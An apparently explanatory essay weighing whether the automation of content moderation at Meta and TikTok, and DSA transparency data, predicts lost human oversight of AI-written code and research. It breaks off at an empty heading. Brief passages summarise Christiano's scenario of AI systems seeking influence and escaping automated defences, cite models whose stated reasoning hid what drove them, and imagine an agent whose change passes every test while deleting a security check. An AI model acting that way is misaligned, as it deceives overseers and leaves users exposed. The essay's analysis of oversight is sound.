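# Is the automation of content moderation a good guide to losing human oversight of AI work?

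## Content moderation, AI-produced work and the comparison between them

Content moderation is deciding whether posts, adverts or accounts break a platform's rules or the law, and acting on the decision. Social media companies once gave most of this work to people, who judged the material item by item. The volume became too large for them, and software now does most of the sorting. *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation* (Feerst, 2022) put the volume at 500 million posts a day on Twitter and more than 700,000 hours of new video a day on YouTube. According to *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026), machine learning systems are the first line of moderation on almost all major platforms, while people mostly handle edge cases, hear appeals and label examples for training.

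AI-produced work is code, research, analysis or other output made mainly by an AI system at a person's request. People who compare it with content moderation want to know whether human checking of this work will decline the way human review of posts did.

### One post, from rule to audit

In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a picture on Instagram to raise awareness of breast cancer. It had a title in Portuguese and eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered female nipples. Instagram removed it. The case reached the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews moderation decisions by Instagram's owner, Meta (then called Facebook). The Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* describes each step of the case.

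Moderation starts from a rule. Facebook's standard on adult nudity banned uncovered female nipples but made exceptions for health, including breast cancer awareness. Instagram's guidelines did not mention that exception.

The next step is detection, or finding an item that may break the rule. Users can report a post, or software can find it. Some software compares digital fingerprints, called hashes, to find copies of images that the platform has already judged. Other programs, called classifiers, sort items into categories. The classifier in the Brazilian case picked out the post because it had been trained to recognise nudity in photographs.

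Software can detect a possible violation without deciding what to do about it. Feerst distinguishes software that flags an image for a person to judge from software that blocks the image by itself once it is, say, 95 percent confident. *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) describes hate speech classifiers that send a post to a human reviewer at a lower level of confidence and remove it automatically only at a very high one. No person took part in the decision on the Brazilian post, but people did decide whether to allow a video of a speech in Pakistan's parliament in 2023. *Platforms on the hook* (Vargas Penagos, 2025) recounts that Meta's systems flagged the video 45 times, two human reviewers reached opposite verdicts, and a panel of experts then found no violation.

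In that case, Instagram removed the post. Platforms can also take milder measures, such as adding a warning screen or reducing distribution, or harsher ones, such as suspending the account. The platform then notifies the user. Instagram told the Brazilian user that the post broke its guidelines, but not that software had made the decision. European Union law now requires platforms to file a statement of reasons for each moderation action.

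The user appealed to Facebook, which had said publicly that not every appeal would get human review, and the post stayed down. The company recognised the error and restored the post only after the Oversight Board took the case. The post came back in early December, more than a month after the October awareness campaign had ended.

An audit, unlike an appeal, does not depend on somebody complaining. People re-judge a random sample of decisions (the audit sample) and use it to estimate the error rate of all of them. The Board recommended that Facebook continuously audit a representative sample of its automated removals and publish how many of them human reviewers later reversed. The Oversight Board's *Breast Self-Exam*, a later ruling on a similar wrongful removal, recorded the company's response. Meta said it already did such audits but published nothing to demonstrate it, and it declined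 to guarantee a human appeal against automated removals under the nudity rule. It did improve how its software handled text inside images. According to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, over 30 days in early 2023 the improvements helped send human reviewers 2,500 more items that the system would previously have removed.

An invented example shows how the usual measures of such a system differ. Suppose that 1,000 posts break the nudity rule in a day, and that software removes 900 posts, of which 810 broke the rule. Precision, the fraction of removed posts that broke the rule, is 810 out of 900, or 90 percent. Recall, the fraction of rule-breaking posts that the software caught, is 810 out of 1,000, or 81 percent. Setting a higher confidence threshold for removal usually raises precision and lowers recall. Suppose also that 60 users appeal and 45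 of them win. The reversal rate, the fraction of appealed decisions that reviewers overturn, is then 75 percent, although only 10 percent of all removals were wrong. The two rates differ because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. The appeals restore only half of the 90 wrongly removed posts.

### Classifiers and language models

The classifier that removed the Brazilian post is of an older type. Developers build one by collecting thousands of examples that people have labelled as violating or harmless, from which the program learns which features go with which label. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier is never given the policy itself and has to infer it from the examples. It can therefore learn an exception for breast cancer awareness only if the labelled examples contain enough cases of it. When the rule changes, developers have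 to train the classifier again.

A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that can follow written instructions, can instead read the rule. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes this approach, in which the platform puts the text of its policy into the prompt, the input that the model works from. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) gives it a formal shape: the input joins a task instruction, the policy and the content, and the model estimates the probability of a violation given all three. The contrast with the older type is then easy to write down:

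- classifier: P(violation | content)
- language model: P(violation | instruction, policy, content)

The policy affects the classifier only through its training labels. With a language model, staff can change the rule by editing a sentence. Such a model could in principle read the health exception and the Portuguese title together and leave the post up.

Classifiers of the older type are still in use. OpenAI reports that those trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its policy-reading model. That model is also slow and expensive to run, so the company uses small, fast classifiers to choose what it reads. Neumann and colleagues add that a written policy does not fully control a language model, because the developer's instructions take priority over the platform's and users can write posts designed to subvert the prompt. In mid-2026, Neumann and colleagues judged that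 platforms did not yet widely let such models moderate independently.

The change of method matters for the comparison because a language model can give written reasons for its verdict, whereas a classifier returns little more than a score. An auditor can read those reasons much as a reviewer reads other AI-produced work, but they may mislead. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which a model's stated reasoning did not reflect what drove its actions.

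### Oversight of a code change

Oversight of AI-produced work means that people can find out whether the work is good enough and can correct or stop it if it is not. Code is the clearest example because software teams already have a formal step where somebody checks it.

That point is the pull request, a proposal to change a software project. It shows the lines its author wants to add or delete, usually with a note explaining why. Automatic tests run on the proposal. A colleague reads it, asks for any corrections and approves it, and the team then merges it into the main code. An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little direction, can write the change and open the pull request itself.

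Suppose an AI agent is asked to make password-reset emails arrive faster. Its change works and passes every test, but also deletes the line that makes old reset links expire, so anyone who finds an old email can take over the account. A team with oversight can reliably notice this and block or undo the change.

The team could lose that ability through agent-only review, in which other AI tools approve the change and no human reviewer is recorded. It could also lose it even if a person's name is on every approval. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers who assume that code is correct once it passes its tests, and users who approve so many of an agent's requests that they stop paying attention. In such a team, the records would show that a human reviewed the password change, but the fault would still get through.

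Review and oversight are different, and review is far easier to count. According to Vargas Penagos, review evaluates a decision after somebody has made it, while oversight implies continuous monitoring and influence. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that researchers nonetheless treat the review of outputs as key to overseeing any AI system, and adds that much of the evidence comes from controlled studies of artificial tasks.

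The number of human reviews can be a misleading measure of oversight. A team might merge 100 changes in January, with a person reviewing each one, and 1,000 in December, with AI tools reviewing all of them and people reviewing 300. The number of human reviews would have tripled, but review coverage, the fraction of changes that get human review before they take effect, would have fallen from 100 percent to 30 percent. The human share of review, the fraction of all review decisions that a person makes, would be 300 out of 1,300, or 23 percent.

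### How to judge an argument from analogy

An argument from analogy compares a known case, the source, with a less known one, the target. Because the two share some features, the arguer concludes that the target probably or plausibly has a further feature of the source too. Here the source is content moderation, the target is the checking of AI-produced work, and the further feature is that people stopped making most of the decisions.

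Counting similarities is a poor test of an analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) illustrates this with swans and line segments. "Has the same colour as" behaves logically just like "has the same length as". But these shared logical features have nothing to do with grouping, so the fact that swans of one colour flock together is no reason to expect line segments of equal length to come in groups.

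In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), the philosopher Mary Hesse required that the shared features help to cause the further feature in the source, and that nothing essential to that causal link be known to be missing from the target. Physicists once reasoned about heat as a fluid. The analogy failed Hesse's standard when they learned that heat can be created and destroyed, because conservation was central to the theory of fluid flow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this standard is somewhat too strict, since what counts as essential depends on the conclusion being drawn.

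Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, makes that point part of the test. The arguer first states exactly how the shared features lead to the result in the source, then asks whether the same connection could hold in the target. A difference between the two is critical if it breaks that connection, while other differences, even striking ones, do little harm to the argument.

Vargas Penagos lists the usual reasons for automating content moderation: more content than people can review in real time, the cost of a large workforce, the distress of viewing violent or degrading material, and a belief that human judgement is slow and biased. AI-produced code raises the same problem of volume, since agents, as Mitchell and colleagues note, generate output faster than users can meaningfully review it. But reviewing code does not cause comparable distress. How much this difference matters depends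 on how much of the automation in moderation was a response to distress. At least some of it was. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) describes a push to automate that grew partly out of concern for moderators, alongside the companies' wish to cut costs.

The form of the verdict may be a more important difference between moderation and the review of AI work. A former member of Meta's AI safety staff writes in Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation* that moderation always came down to a yes-or-no decision on an existing post. Mitchell and colleagues point out that long text or code often has no single correct answer to check against. If software displaced moderators because yes-or-no verdicts were simple enough for it to give tolerably well, that reason may not apply, or may apply only later, to the review of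 software changes or research results.

### Two ways to map the cases

The comparison so far treats a post like a code change and a moderator like a code reviewer. Seen this way, the history of moderation is one of evaluation moving from people to software, which now judges most posts.

Another way to compare the cases is to treat software's decision to remove a post as work done by a machine. That decision then corresponds to the code change, and the person who audits it or hears the appeal corresponds to the code reviewer.

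| | The post as the work | The moderation decision as the work |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpart of the code change | A user's post | The software's decision about the post |
| Counterpart of the code reviewer | The moderator | The auditor or appeal reviewer |
| Oversight shrinks when | Software judges posts in place of people | People stop re-judging decisions or cannot reverse them |
| Relevant statistics | Human share of review, review coverage | Error rate in audit samples, reversal rate, share of decisions that people re-judge |

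Suppose software makes 98 of every 100 removal decisions on a platform. If we treat the posts as the work being evaluated, humans do only 2 percent of the review, so human evaluation has nearly disappeared. But if we treat the decisions as the work, the 98 percent measures only how much of that work the software produces. Similarly, knowing that AI writes 98 percent of a company's code doesn't tell us how well anyone checks it.

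To learn that, the platform needs an audit. If people re-judge 1,000 random decisions and find 50 wrong, the error rate is about 5 percent, give or take 1.4 points. This estimate is about as good for a hundred million decisions as for one million, so a small staff can monitor the quality of an enormous output. But the audit corrects only the 50 errors it finds. About 50,000 of a million decisions would be wrong, and most of the people affected would have to rely on an appeal, as the Brazilian user did.

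The second mapping is closer to the worry about AI-produced work, because on both sides of the comparison a machine makes something and a person checks it. In the first, a person usually writes the post and a machine judges it. The first mapping is still the better guide to what companies do with human reviewers once software can do their job passably.

Published arguments that draw on the history of content moderation mostly concern related subjects rather than AI-produced code and research. Zhang and colleagues call that history a "cautionary parallel" for AI red teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses, and the Forum AI essay draws lessons from it for evaluating chatbot answers. The extension to code and research is best treated as a separate argument with no particular author, and there are three main views of it. The first is that moderation shows what happens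 to human evaluation once software becomes cheap and good enough, and that the checking of code and research will follow. The second is that people kept control of moderation by moving to different tasks, since they still write the rules, audit samples and hear appeals. The third is that a post is so much easier to judge than a software change or a research result that the history of moderation is weak evidence about either.

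## The case that moderation shows human evaluation giving way

The pessimistic reading of content moderation is an argument about causes. Platforms had reasons for moving judgement from people to software, and if those reasons apply equally to the review of code and research, that review should go the same way. Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. The volume of material outgrows the people available to review it.
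2. Software becomes good enough on average and costs far less than a reviewer.
3. Each handover from people to software is reasonable by itself.
4. Past human decisions train the software that replaces the people who made them.
5. The tasks that people keep, such as hearing appeals, later come under the same pressure.
6. The same causes act on the review of AI-produced work.

The conclusion is that people will make a shrinking share of the review decisions about AI-produced work and eventually lose oversight of it. But a shrinking share means they will lose oversight only if they also give up the tasks that remain to them.

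### From volume to replacement

Human review was already scarce at Meta before it turned to language models. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) reported that the company decided which posts got no human review using several criteria, including how serious a threat a post was likely to be and how likely it was to go viral. Meta would not say how many of the reports it received never reached a human moderator. Some laws also set deadlines for removing certain material, which favours faster methods. When software judges a post that no person would have read anyway, it does not replace a reviewer. The volume of posts therefore better explains why platforms use software at all than why they take work away from the reviewers they already have.

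The argument depends on software doing the reviewers' job passably at a much lower price. Meta said in 2025 that language models were starting to outperform people in "select policy areas" (quoted in WYSU, 2025), and in 2026 it said that they made fewer mistakes than its reviewers on average.

Software can have a lower overall error rate than human reviewers while making more mistakes in some languages. Suppose reviewers wrongly judge 10 percent of posts in every language, while software wrongly judges 6 percent of posts in a common language and 20 percent in a rare one. If 95 percent of posts are in the common language, the software's overall error rate is 6.7 percent, so a company that looks only at that figure will switch to software. Speakers of the rare language then face twice as many mistakes as before.

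Meta's description of its own decisions fits the premise that each handover is reasonable. In March 2026, the company promised to deploy new AI systems only once they "consistently perform better than our current methods" (Meta, 2026). This test is sensible for any one task. But a company could apply it to fifty tasks in turn, pass it every time, and never consider how many experienced reviewers it should keep in total or whether they could take the work back if the software failed.

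According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), Meta trained its moderation models partly on human reviewers' decisions in appeals. These decisions are useful training examples because an appeal usually concerns a disputed case that somebody has looked at twice. Platforms describe appeals as a human safeguard, but the people who hear them are producing the data a developer would need to automate them. Software teams keep similar records of human decisions in their pull requests.

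This process has a limit, because slang, tactics and rules change, and old decisions become a poor guide to new posts. A company with no human reviewers would run out of fresh examples to train and test its models on. Companies therefore have a reason to keep some reviewers, though perhaps only enough to label a few thousand cases at a time.

The premise about the remaining tasks is mostly a prediction, but Meta provides one piece of evidence for it. In mid-2025, according to heise, the company began to hand most risk assessments for new features on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp to AI. These assessments covered data protection and integrity, the industry's word for protecting a platform from abuse. WYSU attributes the change partly to a years-long push to move faster against TikTok, OpenAI, Snap and other competitors. The staff who did this work examined proposed changes to a product,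 which is considerably closer to reviewing a software change than judging posts is. The example suggests that the pressure to automate extends beyond simple verdicts on posts, at least at Meta, but it does not establish that audits and appeals will also be automated.

### The wider worry about gradual loss of control

Some AI safety researchers worry that people could lose control of society gradually, without machines suddenly seizing power. The argument from moderation is a small version of this worry. Paul Christiano gave an early account of the worry in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argues that machine learning is good at pursuing goals that can be measured quickly, but that many important goals cannot be. A police force, for example, can reduce reported crime more easily than it can prevent crime. For a while, people notice when improving the measure no longer serves the real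 goal, and they correct the measure. As the systems become more complex, these corrections become too hard for human reasoning, so people hand them to machine learning too, which again pursues something measurable.

In the second, darker part of Christiano's account, some AI systems come to seek influence for its own sake. People would need defences against them. If the systems were more sophisticated than people, the defences would have to be automated, and they could then come to seek influence too.

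Christiano's post doesn't mention content moderation, but its argument is easy to apply there. A platform could train its software to reduce successful appeals, which it can count every day, instead of wrongful removals, most of which it never learns about. Christiano also expects that there may be no single moment when everyone recognises that things have gone wrong, as one would expect if each handover looked reasonable when a company made it.

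Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, put more weight on competition. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served human interests tolerably well partly because they needed human labour and thought. Once AI can supply both, these systems depend less on people. Firms that insist on strict human oversight become less competitive than firms that delegate more, and AI labour becomes too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely. They also expect companies to stop investing in human skills as soon as automation looks likely, which makes automation more necessary when it arrives.

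Their paper mentions moderation once, in a list of ways people deliberately guide culture, alongside education and critical discourse. They treat it as an example of human influence and do not cite its automation as evidence of anything. That influence lies largely in choosing what a platform allows, and people at Meta still make that choice. This weakens any attempt to extend their argument by saying that the influence is now passing to machines.

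The moderation record also fits their account of competition only loosely. Meta was worth about $1.4 trillion in June 2026, so it hardly needed to dismiss reviewers to survive. Its behaviour looks at least as much like ordinary cost-cutting as like a response to rivals that threatened its survival. This matters for the comparison because a company that automates to save money, rather than to survive, can stop when its preferences change.

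*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress alongside a gradual loss of human power. The history of moderation can show what happened to one kind of human judgement at two large companies, but it cannot settle whether that assumption holds for civilisation as a whole.

### Meta's reviewers in 2026

Meta had long combined software with human moderators, many of them employed by outside vendors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one. In the March announcement, Meta said it would reduce its reliance on these vendors "over the next few years" and strengthen its internal systems and workforce. Thousands of contractors around the world were then reviewing content for Meta, according to Engadget's *Meta will move away from human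 content moderators*, and the company did not say how many would go.

Meta said software would take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, and areas such as drug sales and scams where offenders keep changing their tactics. People would continue to make the highest-stakes decisions, including those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Part of the plan was to expand moderation rather than transfer existing work to software. Meta said the new systems could work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, whereas it had previously covered about 80 languages.

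In June the Financial Times reported a much faster change. Language models had already taken over about half of Meta's human review requests, and the company intended to cut human review by more than 90 percent for some types of content by the end of the year. According to *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), from the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技, the newspaper had spoken to four people who knew about the plans, and the change was likely to save Meta billions of dollars a year. Meta denied that saving money was the motive and cited quality.

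Accounts differ on when Meta reached one half. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* puts it in 2025, whereas 凤凰网科技 writes that Meta replaced about half of the requests "this year", meaning 2026. The later date is more likely, because in March 2026 Meta was still describing early tests of its more advanced systems. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) also reports that Meta told the Guardian in November that it had begun experimenting with these systems "earlier this year". Meta did use language models for some moderation in 2025, which may explain the confusion. If 2026 is right, a change the company had expected to take years was half complete, by this measure, within about six months.

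The 90 percent figure is a share of the cases that would otherwise have gone to a person, and it covers only some types of content. EMARKETER's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation processes with AI* wrongly describes it as a share of the employees who review certain types of content. Social Media Today (2026) treats it as a share of all moderation decisions when it concludes that AI will soon make virtually all decisions about posts and adverts. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) is closer when it describes Meta as rerouting human review requests to language models.

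Human review can fall by a large percentage while software's share of all decisions rises only a little. Suppose a platform checks 1,000 adverts of one type, and older software settles 900 and sends 100 to people. If language models then take over 90 of those 100, human review requests fall by 90 percent, but software's share of all decisions rises only from 90 to 99 percent.

Reviewers' time may fall by less than the number of requests. If each of the 100 requests took a minute, reviewers spent 100 minutes on them. The ten that remain are probably the hardest, and if they take five minutes each, the platform still needs half of its reviewers' time. The 90 percent figure also doesn't describe human review as a whole. If requests fall by 90 percent for types of content that make up a fifth of the total, and by 50 percent for the rest, the total falls by 58 percent.

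Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes a Guardian report of 25 November in which a Meta employee spoke of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their members. Harrison Dupré instead describes teams left with half or two-thirds of their staff, which understates the largest cuts, since a team that loses two-thirds keeps one third. Both accounts cover only some teams, not the whole moderation workforce. Meta was also making mass layoffs across the company at the time, so it is hard to say how many of these jobs were cut because software could do them.

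The Meta record therefore supports the premises about cost and replacement quite well. Meta found that language models could handle many cases it had been sending to people, and it quickly moved those cases to the models. The record gives less support to the idea that human judgement is disappearing altogether. The people whose work went first were mostly contractors doing routine review, and Meta said it planned to keep employees in charge of designing, training and evaluating the systems.

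### TikTok's job cuts

TikTok has cut its moderation staff repeatedly. In February 2025 it laid off at least a dozen employees in Singapore. *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes these layoffs as the first of two rounds of cuts to the company's trust and safety team, which handles moderation. In August 2025 TikTok announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London, according to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026). Another round in July 2026 affected staff in several countries, and The Straits Times cites a Bloomberg report of about 300 job losses in Dublin.

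These cuts are weaker evidence for the argument than they first appear. TikTok called the 2026 round a reorganisation to centralise parts of its workforce in key operating hubs, and did not attribute it to AI moderation. Closing a team in one city and opening one in another moves human review without reducing it. The reports do not give TikTok's total number of moderators before and after the cuts, so readers cannot tell how far the total fell, if it fell at all. The widely reported loss of more than 450 jobs in Indonesia at the same time should not be counted, because those employees worked in the technology unit of TikTok's shopping business.

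On the other hand, a company has reasons to avoid saying that software has taken its employees' jobs, and TikTok did say that it would keep using new technology to improve safety. Elton reports that automated detection already accounted for more than 97 percent of the 188 million videos TikTok removed in the second quarter of 2026. The cuts are what one would expect if software were displacing moderators there, but outsiders would see much the same cuts if TikTok were only trying to save money or consolidate offices.

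### Whether the decline has been steady

Human review expanded alongside automated review for some years before it declined, though people who use moderation as a warning sometimes speak as if the decline had been steady. After the 2016 American election brought heavy criticism, Meta hired 40,000 content moderators around the world while also investing in detection software, according to Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* (2025).

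The clearest break in the trend came in January 2025, when Meta reduced its automated enforcement. Its filters had searched for violations of any rule. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that they would now focus on illegal material and severe violations, and that the company would act on less severe ones only after someone reported the post. He also wanted to require much higher confidence before the filters removed anything. In the terms used earlier for the nudity rule, Meta was giving up recall to gain precision.

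The results appeared within months. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2018. Spam removals halved in one quarter, from 730 million to 366 million. Removal counts also depend on how much spam people post, so the new policy may not explain the whole drop. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says that the company halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States and that the amount of violating content left visible was largely unchanged for most types of problem.

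Automation can therefore be reversed if a company chooses to reverse it. Meta had working classifiers and switched some of them off, a decision that the technology neither forced nor prevented. The company's reasons included the classifiers' mistakes and, by Platformer's account, a wish to please the incoming American president.

However, the reversal did not return the work to people. Posts that the filters would have caught now stayed up unless a user complained. Kayyali noted that the same announcement suggested Meta would use more generative AI, even as it cut back other kinds of automation. Language models took over a large part of human review the following year.

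A change like this can even make human review look more extensive than it is. Suppose software makes 950 moderation decisions a day and people make 50, or 5 percent of the total. If the company then stops searching for minor violations and software makes only 450 decisions, the human share doubles to 10 percent, even though people review no more posts than before.

Meta also backed away from a plan to cut its own staff. According to a Reuters investigation described by Klaric (2026) in *The Pulse*, the company's leaders had decided to reduce team sizes by 60 percent because of AI before Zuckerberg changed his mind. The plan concerned Meta's teams in general, not moderators in particular, but managers can announce an AI-driven reduction and then abandon it. Plans for the end of 2026 may also change.

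The most important question for the worry about losing control is whether a company could still reverse course after many years of automation. In a comment under Christiano's post, Carl Shulman thought that intermediate outcomes would be unstable. He expected people to use AI systems that were fairly well aligned with human aims to undo harms such as Facebook's pursuit of clicks. If people had lost the power to undo such harms, he thought they would go on to lose almost all control over the future. Shulman was writing about how Facebook recommends content, but the same test applies to moderation, and by that test Meta still had the power to change course in January 2025.

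Engineers can turn a filter off by changing its settings, but a company that wants its reviewers back has to recruit them, train them, and rebuild teams that knew particular languages and kinds of abuse. The longer it has gone without them, the harder this becomes. At Meta, human review expanded and then declined in bursts after decisions by management, so "steadily" is the wrong word. The argument is more defensible if it claims that companies find it easier to remove human review than to bring it back.

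### Disturbing material

Platforms could automate moderation to spare people from disturbing material, a reason that software companies do not share. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated videos for TikTok for three years, told Elton that the job involved pornography, terrorism, child sexual exploitation, rape, self-harm and cruelty to animals. Few people would want to preserve such work for its own sake. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, listed sparing reviewers from the worst material among the possible benefits of Meta's March 2026 plan. Software can be the better choice for a video that would harm whoever had to watch it, even if the software is less accurate than a person.

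Concern for moderators explains only part of what Meta did. The company also listed drug sales and scams as work for software, and the difficulty it gave there was that offenders kept changing their methods. The models that the Financial Times described were reviewing adverts as well as posts, and most adverts do not traumatise anyone. The timing also suggests other causes. Moderators had been watching violent material for years before Meta announced that it would rely less on the firms that employed them, and by then it had language models that could do more of the job. Under Bartha's test for analogies, the difference weakens the analogy between moderation and code review but does not defeat it, because volume and cost seem to have been enough to cause much of the change.

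Moderators' distress has also affected how the public responds. Heer quotes the journalist Charles Arthur, who finds it tricky that people disapprove when moderators suffer trauma, then complain about lost jobs and accountability when AI does the work instead. A platform that replaces moderators can tell its critics that it has spared people from harm, but a software company that stops having engineers read its code can defend the change only on speed, cost or the quality of the result.

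The software company may also have more to lose from a mistake. A platform that wrongly removes a post mostly harms the user, but a company that merges a serious fault into its own product may have to repair the service, compensate customers and explain itself to regulators. "Good enough on average" is therefore a higher standard for code than for posts wherever one bad change can cost more than years of reviewers' salaries. Companies then have a reason to keep people reviewing their riskiest changes for longer, but much less reason to pay for human review of routine ones.

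## What the figures on automated moderation measure

The argument that human evaluation is giving way depends on the claim that people make a smaller share of moderation decisions than they once did. The evidence from Meta in 2026 came from people who knew its plans and from the company's own statements. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has produced much larger public records, in which platforms report how far they relied on software for each action. These records show very high automation at TikTok, but they are a poor guide to whether the human share has fallen, because platforms use the same labels for different things and leave out many of their decisions.

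### The database and the transparency reports

When a platform removes or restricts a user's content, the DSA requires it to send the user a statement of reasons. The platform must also send a copy, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. Each statement describes the restriction, its grounds and the circumstances of the decision. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the database does not contain the posts, so outsiders cannot use it to check whether a decision was right.

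The European Commission's *API and Schema* lists two compulsory fields on automation. The platform answers yes or no for "automated detection", and chooses between fully automated, partially automated and not automated for "automated decision". The correct entries for the Brazilian breast cancer post would have been "yes" and "fully automated". If a user had reported the post and a moderator had removed it, they would have been "no" and "not automated". Cases in between are harder to classify because the schema doesn't define the three options for the decision.

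The DSA also requires transparency reports, which give totals instead of individual actions. Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU publish them twice a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template for data from July 2025 onwards. Platforms must state how many measures they took solely by automated means and how many without automation. They must also give the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated systems and the number of their moderators in full-time equivalents. The first reports on this template appeared in early 2026. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026), the Commission also aligned the categories in the database with those in the template, so that anyone can look for mismatches between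 the database and the reports.

The template is also ambiguous. One column is headed "Number of measures taken after detection with solely automated means", but the instructions are to report measures taken "solely using automated means". If software finds every suspicious post on a platform and people decide what to do with each one, the platform would enter all of its actions if it followed the heading but none if it followed the instructions.

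### The first statements, from 2023

Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2023), in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, analysed 156 million statements from the database's first two months. The statements came from eight platforms: Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat, X, LinkedIn and Pinterest. The platforms marked 60.67 percent of these decisions as fully automated, 31.48 percent as partially automated and 7.74 percent as not automated. Software had detected 89.45 percent of the items.

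Detection figures show little about whether a person or software made the decision. Software had found the item in about 72 percent of the decisions marked "not automated". TikTok's figure of more than 97 percent for videos removed in the second quarter of 2026 also measures detection, and it doesn't show how many of those videos a person looked at.

The 60.67 percent mainly reflects TikTok's practices, because TikTok filed 64 percent of the statements. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2025) examined each platform separately, using 353 million statements from the first 100 days, and found that TikTok marked about 92 percent of its actions as fully automated. If the same rate held in the first two months, TikTok accounted for about 59 of the 60.67 percentage points, and the other seven platforms together marked about one decision in twenty as fully automated.

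Trujillo and colleagues also compared the statements with the platforms' reports from 2023. In its report for September of that year, TikTok said it had removed 45 percent of violating non-advertising content automatically, whereas the figure from its statements for a partly overlapping period was 95 percent. X marked none of its statements as automated in any way, but reported that 36.5 percent of its 56,000 actions on content and 74.3 percent of its two million actions on accounts were automated.

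Meta reported that it had removed content automatically in 94 percent of cases on Facebook and 98 percent on Instagram, but it marked no statement as fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that Meta may have chosen the label "partially automated" because its reviewers check the accuracy of the automated systems. They disagree with that choice, since no person takes part in the action itself. If their guess is right, Meta's label combines two roles that the comparison with AI-produced work has to keep apart. A person who audits a sample of the software's decisions is overseeing the software, but has not helped to make the other decisions.

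### The same platforms two years later

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms Under the Digital Services Act*, examined all 630 million statements that the same eight platforms filed for the second half of 2025. Five of the platforms can be compared directly with the first 100 days:

| Platform | September 2023 to January 2024 | July to December 2025 |
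|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 92% fully automated | 91% fully automated |
| Facebook | None fully automated | None fully automated |
| Instagram | None fully automated | None fully automated |
| Pinterest | 98% partially automated, without automated detection | 99% partially automated, without automated detection |
| X | All not automated | Nearly all not automated |

In the TikTok row, the automated share is high but does not rise steadily. Showing that software is gradually displacing people there would require data from before September 2023, because most of the change had evidently happened by then. However, by late 2025, TikTok's statements to the database and its transparency report roughly agreed on the automated share of the actions it took on its own initiative. If the 45 percent in the 2023 report was right at the time, automation at TikTok did rise a great deal, and the database does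 not show the rise because TikTok's early statements overstated the automated share.

Combining the platforms' figures would give the opposite impression, that automation was declining. In the first 100 days, TikTok filed 52 percent of the eight platforms' statements, and about half of all statements were fully automated. In the second half of 2025, TikTok filed only 27 percent, mainly because its daily filings had halved, while Pinterest and Facebook were filing more. Even if YouTube, Snapchat and LinkedIn had marked all their statements as fully automated, the fully automated share for the eight platforms combined could not have exceeded about a third. The combined share therefore fell steeply, although none of the five platforms in the table noticeably changed its practice.

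The figure on the database's front page has the same weakness on a larger scale. In early September 2026 the European Commission put the fully automated share at 43 percent of 3.8 billion statements filed over 180 days by 367 platforms, including shops and app stores. In *Automated Transparency*, Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) reported that Google Shopping alone had filed 52 percent of the statements in a sample from November 2023. Comparing the 43 percent with the 60.67 percent for social media would mostly mean comparing product listings with posts.

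X marked practically all of its statements as free of automation and as decisions made on the day the content appeared, a combination that Trujillo and colleagues call implausible. The statements also cover only a small part of its moderation. X filed about 220,000 of them for the half-year, nearly all about synthetic media, while its transparency report lists almost 21 million actions taken on its own initiative. The researchers suspect that separate teams prepare the two records. X's "not automated" label is therefore no evidence that people still do the moderating there.

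Facebook and Instagram again claimed extensive automation in their reports but marked no statement in the database as fully automated. The reported transfer of about half of Meta's human review requests to language models came after these statements. If Meta keeps marking its decisions "partially automated" whether or not a person saw the post, the transfer could be completed without showing up in the database.

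Almost all of Pinterest's statements describe partially automated decisions, but its report gives very high levels of solely automated action. YouTube and LinkedIn also reported far more automation in their totals than in their statements. The two meanings of the template's column on solely automated means could explain some of these differences. Trujillo and colleagues caution that they cannot identify the cause from the data, and that it might equally be error or a different way of counting. They ask the Commission for explicit definitions of solely, partially and non-automated moderation.

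### Precision, recall and missed violations

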